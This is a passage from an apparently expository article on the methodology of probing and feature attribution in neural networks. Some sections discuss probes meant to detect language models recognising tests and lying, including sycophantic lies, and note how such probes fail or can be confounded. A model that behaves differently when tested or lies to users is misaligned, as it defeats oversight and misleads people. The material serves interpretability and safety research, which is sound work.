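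Two studies found more in trained networks than in random ones, so the result does not extend to probing in general. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes did significantly worse on random networks than on trained ones, averaged over 247 tasks about word forms and grammar. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three current language models for individual dimensions that track a feature. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and their random counterparts between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which random layers preserve.

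Comparing two scores can also hide a real contribution. Suppose that 90 words in every 100 have only one possible tag, and that a layer has kept nothing except the right tags for the other ten. A probe on this layer alone does badly, while one on plain word vectors gets at least 90, so subtracting one score from the other makes the layer look worthless. Yet the layer contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe both:

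conditional score = score of [B; R] − score of [B; 0]

B is the baseline, R is the representation, and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The second probe gets zeros in place of R. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The conditional score shows that only the part already present in the word embeddings fades, while the part that comes from context persists into deeper layers. Something similar might explain why BERT's last layers failed the salmon test on parts of speech. Random layers tend to preserve the identity of words, but trained layers may replace some of it with information that is harder to get.

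Even similar scores can have different origins. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used probes to look for a signature of memorised text in Pythia-70M. Averaged over the layers, the effect in a random version of the model was about three-fifths as large as in the trained one (0.188 against 0.323). This average concealed most of the difference between them. In the random model the effect peaked at the first layer and was gone by the sixth, while in the trained model it peaked at the fourth, at 0.643.

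### Which null model answers which question

"Random" can refer to the labels, the layers or the whole network, and each comparison rules out something different:

| Comparison | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score isn't due to luck or overfitting |
| Control task | The real labels are easier to learn than arbitrary labels for the same words |
| Network with all weights random | Training made the property easier to read |
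| Random layers over trained embeddings | Training the layers made it easier to read |
| Word embeddings, averaged over the text | Reading the words in context made it easier to read |

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. It probed language models for comparisons between numbers. Probes already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the model before any training. With shuffled labels, they stayed below 0.56, close to chance, which made the real result look sound. The same numbers appeared in both the probe's training and test questions, so a probe could learn a value for each number and compare the values itself. Shuffling the labels can't reveal that shortcut because it destroys the shortcut too.

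The same objection applies to some current work, including *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in seven language models. As controls, the researchers randomised the labels or the input words used to train the probe. They also found that probes with fewer than 80 parameters still worked well. A probe that read emotive words out of a random network could also pass both randomisation controls. The researchers report that a probe on the embedding layer scored close to 50%, but that probe saw only the last token of the text, whereas a random network would also mix in earlier tokens.

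*Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether activations reveal who wrote a text, uses stricter comparisons. Besides shuffled labels, it compares its probes with a probe on the average of the input embeddings and with classifiers that use only short strings of letters, short strings of words, or 14 surface statistics such as sentence length. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also tries classifiers on strings of letters, as well as random projections of the activations. It warns that these projections keep some of the original information and so don't provide a chance level.

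A control works best when it preserves the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help the model if copied in when it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls in both models tested, by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

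The place-name experiment looks different again when the comparison is with word embeddings from outside the model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated a well-known study whose authors had taken such probes as evidence that language models build a model of the world. The probes predicted the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died:

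| What the probe reads | R², latitude | R², longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century, nothing else | 0.96 | 0.97 | – | 1.00 |

GloVe vectors, which can't take context into account, score more than half as high as Llama at predicting coordinates. The last row shows that knowing the country is enough to beat Llama, so R² here mostly measures whether the probe puts a place in the right country. Fournier and colleagues found the same problem in word offsets when they shuffled the word pairs, because much of the agreement came from the positions of whole classes. Within countries, where a map ought to help, Llama does better than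 GloVe but still orders places poorly. When Barenholtz held out an entire continent, every set of vectors did worse than predicting the average location.

Some of Llama's lead comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Vectors with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article, which removes that ambiguity, reached an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates. Llama scored 0.89 and 0.90 on the same places, and its typical error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the vectors. Barenholtz also found that averaged word vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched control sentences with scores of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The 25 language models in the original study scored 0.91 to 1.00.

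Unlike a random network, word embeddings are trained on text and may hold real geographical structure, so they are not a null model in the same sense. If a probe does as well on them as on a language model, its success doesn't require anything the model computes from context, but the model could still have a map. Barenholtz makes this reservation too, and notes that the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture, vector size and amount of training text. Even a probe that beats all of these baselines may be reading something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

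### When a negative result is informative

A probe may find nothing because it is too weak. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who uses a probe to check a language model for gender information. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe separates the two groups perfectly, scoring 1.0. On realistic text, where only about three sentences in ten mention gender, the same probe scores 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, it scores 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance. The model is the same in all three tests, so it would be wrong to report the last result as an absence of bias.

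Hai and Li derive the best score that a probe can reach. Let α be the share of texts that carry a gender marker, and s the distance between the two groups' centres, measured in units of the spread within each group. Then

best score = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither is marked. Even if the groups are perfectly separated, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − α)²/2, which is 0.755 when α is 0.3. The auditor's 0.70 is therefore close to the maximum.

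They also estimate the smallest share of marked texts that an audit of n texts can detect:

α\* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here z₁ depends on how often the auditor will tolerate a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the audit should catch a real effect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they add up to about 2.49. With 100 texts and groups two units apart, at least a quarter of the texts must carry a marker. Using four times as many texts would halve the required share. Hai and Li argue that if the share is below this threshold, the auditor should report the result as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

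The formulas assume that each group forms a bell-shaped cluster and that unmarked texts fall midway between them. Hai and Li checked their predictions on artificial data with a known separation and on six language models. They also show that a linear probe can miss groups that lie far apart along a curved surface, because it measures only the straight-line distance between them. A negative result from a linear probe therefore doesn't rule out information that a non-linear probe could find.

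Their threshold is for detecting a difference from chance, but the same question arises when the comparison is with random networks. BERT's later layers showed a growing lead on sentiment that never reached significance, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to confirm a small advantage. More test sentences would reduce the noise, but more training sentences for the probe could shrink the lead, since Zhang and Bowman found that random networks catch up as the probe is trained on more examples. A finding of "no difference" therefore applies only to the amount of probe training data used, and it is informative only if the experiment could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

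## Does a probe detect the concept or something that accompanies it?

Many probes detect something that accompanies the concept. To train a probe, researchers collect texts that have a property and texts that lack it. The two collections nearly always differ in other ways, such as layout, length, vocabulary or source, and a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting any of these. The analogy test had a similar weakness, because the right answer was often close to the input word whether or not the offsets matched. Comparing the model with a random network doesn't solve the problem, since training can also make layout and vocabulary easier for a probe to detect.

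### Tests and things that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently during tests, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers have looked for this ability by training probes to separate benchmark questions from messages that people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout that chat messages lack, often with lettered options, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone.

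Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and layout separately:

| Layout | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues in MuTual | ShareGPT messages |

ShareGPT is a collection of chatbot conversations, and MuTual is a benchmark of dialogues. Another language model did the rewriting. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew as many ShareGPT messages from each band as there were benchmark questions in it, which gave 1,076 of each.

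The probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, and another on all four groups. At layer 24, they classified these percentages of prompts as evaluation:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
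|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe misclassified nearly every prompt whose layout and purpose disagreed, and probes on other layers had almost the same error rates. Tone made little difference. The probe still classified ShareGPT messages as ordinary use when they were rewritten in academic prose without the benchmark layout. Some rewritten prompts accidentally contained filled-in answers, which at first hid part of the problem. Removing these raised the error on multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to about 95%.

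Training on all four groups cut the error to 7.2%, which Devbunova takes as evidence that the probe had learned the purpose of a prompt. But every ordinary-use prompt in the study came from ShareGPT, and no evaluation prompt did. The rewritten messages kept their original topics, so the second probe could have recognised the topics that people raise with chatbots. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so the test couldn't expose this shortcut. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching didn't cover them. Little in the opening line of a dialogue suggests a test, so the perfect score on the MuTual lines is easier to explain by where they came from than by what they were for.

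Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A probe that separated ShareGPT from everything else would have classified them all as evaluation, so the simplest version of the source explanation fails. But a probe that recognised the four benchmarks in its training data would produce the same result. A better test would be to train a probe on several conversational benchmarks and hold out another.

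### When the source and the label coincide

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a strict rule for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Someone who has only the texts should be unable to do better than chance at telling which ones the model saw. Seen and unseen texts that come from different sources break this rule. The rule suits Braun's problem because whether a model has seen a text isn't a property of the text. Probes for evaluation awareness can't meet it, because a model can recognise a test only if something in the prompt indicates that it is one. The most researchers can do then is make the test and non-test prompts differ only in that cue.

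Studies of reasoning often use a different benchmark for each type of reasoning, so a question's benchmark determines its label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions each from benchmarks of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation for some evidence). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to identify the benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels divide the questions in the same way.

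Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They predicted each activation vector from the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

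That conclusion doesn't follow, because the source was one of the variables they removed. Suppose that one coordinate of the activations averages 2 on deductive questions, 5 on inductive ones and 8 on abductive ones. A regression on the source predicts 2, 5 and 8, so the remainders average zero in all three groups. A linear probe would then have almost nothing left to use, even if the coordinate were a perfect representation of reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the option count and response length in future. They also found that the probe stayed nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options per question, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The study shows that this common design can't distinguish reasoning from format, but it doesn't show that the probe was detecting format.

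### One direction for each choice of wording

Matched prompts remove many of these shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same task, style, length and topic, and differed only in wording that suggested a test or real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained some of its probes on sentences where a model first mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and on sentences of the same length and format from reasoning that never mentioned it. Researchers still have to choose the wording, so a probe could detect that wording instead of the concept.

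Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that choice matters. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs, and put identical task text inside each framing. The direction for a pair is the average activation under the test framing minus the average under the ordinary one. A model's score is how well this direction separates 400 other prompts at the best layer.

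Researchers had used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests, and two published studies found opposite trends. Noël produced both trends in four Qwen2.5 models by keeping the test framing fixed and changing only the ordinary-use framing, which moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. A correlation over four models is normally weak evidence, but each pair's trend was largely the same when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test prompts. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

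Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged 0.37. A direction built from one pair of framings picks up that pair's peculiarities, as did the single-pair offsets that rarely led to "remarry". Averaging over several pairs reduces these peculiarities. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, Noël estimates that comparing them reliably takes about nine framings. Current practice uses one.

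The 400 test prompts also had a confound. The evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words separated them with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noël also built directions with no consistent meaning by randomly flipping the sign of each prompt pair's contribution. Their scores were 70% to 116% of those that one of the earlier studies had published for the same models. The other study's main finding, that scores rise with model size, weakened less. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, although Noël couldn't run the stricter check with meaningless directions on that study. These results don't show that models can't recognise tests, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

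### Correct answers and probable answers

A probe for correctness may instead detect how likely the model is to give an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is what happens with correctness, safety and social bias. They call the set of all outputs that lead to the same answer its basin, and define the answer's mass as

m(a) = the sum of P(y) over all outputs y that give answer a

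where P(y) is the probability that the model produces y. If a model solves an arithmetic problem in many different ways and usually arrives at 18, then 18 has a large mass. A good model usually gives the right answer the largest mass, so a probe can score well on correctness by reading mass.

To separate the concept from what accompanies it, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of right and wrong answers, always labelling the right answer as positive. In one condition, the right answer had the larger mass in every training pair, and in the other it had the smaller mass. They compared both probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. On the same test questions, probes trained in the first condition beat the baseline and probes trained in the second fell below it, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

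They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer had the larger mass. On the four-option questions of ARC-Challenge, these probes picked the right answer 69.7% to 83.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50.0% to 65.4% for the baseline.

The results show that a correctness probe can succeed without learning correctness, but they don't show that every such probe detects only probability mass. When the right answer has the smaller mass, the model prefers the wrong one, so labelling the right answer positive trains the probe to favour the answer the model rejects. A probe that detected which answer the model believes would also reverse, so the experiment can't distinguish what a model believes from what it is likely to say.

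The effect was also smaller on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. There, the probe trained on low-mass right answers still chose a correct solution for 70.7% of questions, compared with 78.7% for the other probe. These figures are hard to interpret, because any probe will choose a correct solution when all the model's sampled solutions are right. Testing probes on pairs of right and wrong answers with equal mass, or on cases in which a model says something it doesn't believe, would be more informative.

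### Truth and lies

Besides differing in truth, true and false statements can differ in which words occur together. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated versions. The scores are AUROCs, the same kind of measure as the pairing consistency score, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. The probes were almost perfect on the simple facts from layer 4 onwards, but scored about 0 on the negated facts in layers 4 to 10.

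A probe that detected whether the words in a sentence belong together would behave this way, since "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probes generalised well to negated statements. Near-perfect accuracy on the original statements was therefore weak evidence of what a probe had learned at a given layer.

Two 2025 studies seemed to reach different conclusions about whether truth has a single direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, though probes transferred between tasks that required recalling facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

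Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that both results can be right, because a model can have general and specialised truth directions at once. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well between those five types, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so true statements broke the user's expectation and counted as lies. A probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0 on the second kind, and one that detected honesty in context would score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither.

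A probe trained on all the datasets together scored high on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer doesn't prove there is no general direction, because a probe trained on one dataset may mix general and specialised directions. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds.

Results for lie detectors vary as widely. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on identical answers that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested probes on a benchmark of lies that language models had produced themselves. The scores were:

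| Study and probe | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *Probing and Steering*, best probe | Same kind as training | 1.000 |
| *Probing and Steering*, best probe | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| *Probing and Steering*, best probe | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
| Apollo Research's probe, larger model | Roleplaying | 0.964 |
| Al Zami and colleagues, trained on one dataset | Same dataset | 0.983 |
| Al Zami and colleagues, trained on one dataset | Five other datasets | 0.732 |
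| Al Zami and colleagues, trained on instructed honesty and lying | New lies under new instructions | 0.971 |

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* suggests that its probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, which would explain the gap in its results. In AI Liar, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples differ in their instructions rather than their answers, whereas in Roleplaying the answers differ. The paper also suggests that Apollo's probe did better because it used a much larger model, but the two probes may have differed in other ways too.

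Testing a probe on new subject matter can't rule out a shortcut that also works there. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on facts from one domain, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. Every lie came after the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have recognised the prompt template.

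Al Zami and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. In one part of their benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it has already shown it can answer. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether the reply denied knowledge therefore separated lies from honest answers with a score of 0.916, without using the model's activations.

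The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Three directions built from the difference between deceptive and honest characters the model had played scored between 0.712 and 0.721. Random directions could score as high, even though these scores look well above chance. The middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions reached up to 0.733. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so their activations probably differed in many ways, and even a random direction could pick up some of these differences.

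Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It did better, scoring 0.793. The result held clearly on Mistral (0.840, with random directions reaching 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which supplied only 34 suitable lies. Even this direction could have been detecting differences between the questions instead of the model's knowledge. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of honest answers as lies, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half the lies on any model, which limits their use for practical lie detection.

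Some probes still work when the obvious word cues change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) introduces 200 pairs of sentences in which a mild word changes the moral meaning, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The probe was trained on three types of pairs and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of the key words. It was 84.8% accurate, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that used only word counts. But word counts are a weak baseline because they don't capture the similarity between an unfamiliar word and a familiar one. Averaged word embeddings can capture it, so they would be a stronger baseline.

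Reblitz-Richardson also found a counterpart to the easy relations of the analogy test. During the training of OLMo-2 1B, the probes for four properties reached 70% accuracy in the order of how well individual words separated the data:

| Property | Accuracy from words alone (%) | Training steps to 70% probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly moral words | 86 | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 80 | 2,000 |
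| Moral meaning from context | 63 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical correctness | 59 | 6,000 |

The moral dataset was easier to separate by vocabulary, so the last column alone does not show that the model learned morality before grammar.

### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the model uses it. Ravichander et al. and Elazar et al. both examined this question in 2021. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Elazar et al.'s method, which uses a probe to find the direction that carries a feature, removes that direction from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes.

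Later work has found several cases in which probes can read information that the model doesn't need for its task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that process nested brackets, where the next closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Probes could read which bracket that was, how deep the nesting went, and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it. The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable because the interventions were different, but the first result shows that depth and distance were readable even though the model didn't need them.

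Results are similar in larger models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer to 73.9% of the questions that the model had just answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were readable in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often had little influence on the words the model predicted. Ying and colleagues found that adding their general truth direction to a smaller Llama model slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while most of the specialised directions strengthened it.

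A low probe score also doesn't prove that a model ignores something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the objects' activations, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer.

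Even if a model uses a direction, that direction may not represent the concept in the probe's label. If removing the direction found by the standard evaluation-awareness probe changed Llama's answers, the reason could be that Llama responds differently to multiple-choice layouts, whether or not it recognises a test.

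## Do tests of feature attribution measure what the model relies on?

Most tests measure something that often accompanies reliance, such as whether the highlighted part of a photograph covers the object. For images, attribution scores form a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. A neat map is persuasive in the same way as "king − man + woman = queen", and there is usually no known correct map to check it against. Researchers have therefore tried randomising the model, comparing the map with the object's position, deleting the highest-scoring parts of the image, and building tasks in which they know what the map should show.

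### What an attribution score means

Write S(x) for the score that a model gives one class, such as "bird", when its input is x, and xⱼ for one part of the input, such as a pixel. The simplest method takes the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when that part changes slightly:

gradient score = ∂S/∂xⱼ

If the model's output has levelled off, the gradient is zero even for a part that matters. Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x̄, often a black image, and multiplying by the distance travelled:

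integrated-gradients score = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

Perturbation methods replace one part with another value x′ⱼ and record the change:

perturbation score = S(x) − S(x with xⱼ replaced by x′ⱼ)

SHAP, another popular method, averages changes like this over many combinations of present and missing parts.

The formulas can disagree even when the input has only one part. Here are the scores for three invented models at x = 3, with a baseline of 0:

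| Invented model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Replace 3 with 0 | Replace 3 with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1, then stays flat: min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily: x/3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rises to 2, then falls: min(x, 4 − x) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

These numbers are all correct, because each formula concerns a different change to the input. The phrase "what the model relies on" is ambiguous until someone specifies the change.

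Researchers call an attribution "faithful" to the extent that it reflects the model, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that they measure this in several ways that aren't equivalent. One test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Integrated gradients passes this test by construction, but so would a method that credited the whole difference to one randomly chosen part of the input.

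### Randomising the model

If a saliency map shows what a trained model has learned to use, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They used a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

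Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model.

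Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a small network that slides one three-by-three filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of positive results, so they get the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

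A second experiment used networks trained to memorise shuffled training labels. The networks got over 95% of these labels right but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the digit's shape was unrelated to its label.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers, starting from the top, and its verdict on integrated gradients depended on how it compared the maps. After many layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute values of the scores kept a similar ranking. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are noise. When the comparison kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether the method appeared to work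 therefore depended on a separate processing step, dropping the signs, much as word-analogy results depended on excluding the input words from the possible answers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks were too easy to be informative. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds mainly to the digit because the background is blank, so the two maps can match even if the method is faithful to both networks. ImageNet has a milder form of this problem because most of its photographs show one object near the centre.

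They therefore trained a network to tell whether half of a digit was missing, which requires different parts of the image from recognising the digit. Guided backpropagation had failed on the standard task, but it passed on this one, where its map for the trained network differed clearly from its map for a random one. The easy relations in the Google set also distorted the results of the analogy test, but they made embeddings look better, whereas the easy images made an attribution method look worse.

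Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more faults. The first is in the similarity measure. One common choice, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor when the noise is strong. The test counts low similarity as good, so pure noise gets nearly the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

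The second fault is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make it affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group's activations are five times as strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the stronger group's weighted total is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 6% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation, and a method can make the maps before and after less similar than that only by becoming less faithful.

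These faults affect how methods rank. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods under randomisation, but better when Binder and colleagues covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and measured how far the class score fell. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect too. They advise using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass.

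The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its image model, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a map of noise would also have changed.

### Comparing the map with the object

A second kind of test scores a map by how well it covers the object the label names. In the pointing game, for instance, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on the object. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method can do well by always pointing there.

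In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) measured how well methods trained only on image labels can locate objects. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), reads a map from the activations in the network's final layers. As a baseline map, they used the same round blob in the centre of every image. On ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the score is the percentage of images in which the overlap between the box drawn from the map and the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. On OpenImages, the score is a measure of pixel-by-pixel precision.

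| Dataset | Centre blob | CAM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 11.0 |
| CUB | 59.7 | 68.8 | 9.1 |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 13.3 |

The blob serves the same purpose as Linzen's baseline of returning the nearest neighbour of b. Both are based on where the right answers usually lie and make no use of the thing under test. The nearest neighbour reached two-fifths of the normal analogy score in Linzen's main comparison, and the blob reaches about four-fifths of CAM's score. With randomly chosen settings, the methods often did worse than the blob on the bird photographs.

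The benchmark had also given a false impression of progress. Papers on later methods had reported raising accuracy on the birds from CAM's 49.4% to as much as 62.3%, on a stricter score that also required the right label. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same data for tuning and the best threshold for drawing its boxes, the average scores of five later methods ranged from 1.1 points below CAM's to 0.2 above it. They didn't test gradient maps, so we can't tell from these results how much of a gradient map's success comes from the centre.

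Beating the centre baseline shows only that a method finds objects. Choe and colleagues describe a network that recognises ducks. Water appears in more duck photographs than ducks' feet do, so it can be better evidence for the label. They prove that in such a case no threshold on the evidence can separate the duck from its background, even if the evidence is exactly right. A faithful attribution map would highlight the water, and the localisation test would count that as an error. The analogy test had a similar fault, because it barred "white" as the colour of sugar, but this affected only a few relations. The localisation test has the fault whenever a model uses the background, and whether it does is often what an auditor most wants to find out.

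Localisation remains a common test of new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports pointing-game scores and two measures of overlap with the object on ImageNet, where the centre blob scored so well. The paper treats these results as evidence that the method is faithful, because they agree with its deletion tests. This agreement is weaker evidence if both kinds of test give compact maps higher scores, as deletion tests appear to.

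### Deleting the important parts

Deletion tests address the question more directly because they measure changes in the model's output. A researcher removes the parts of each image that the attribution ranks highest, often by painting them grey, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. But the model wasn't trained on photographs with grey patches, so its accuracy may fall because the altered images differ from its training data, regardless of what the patches cover.

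Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect is. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% after they greyed out 90% of the pixels at random. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels greyed out reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

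They proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

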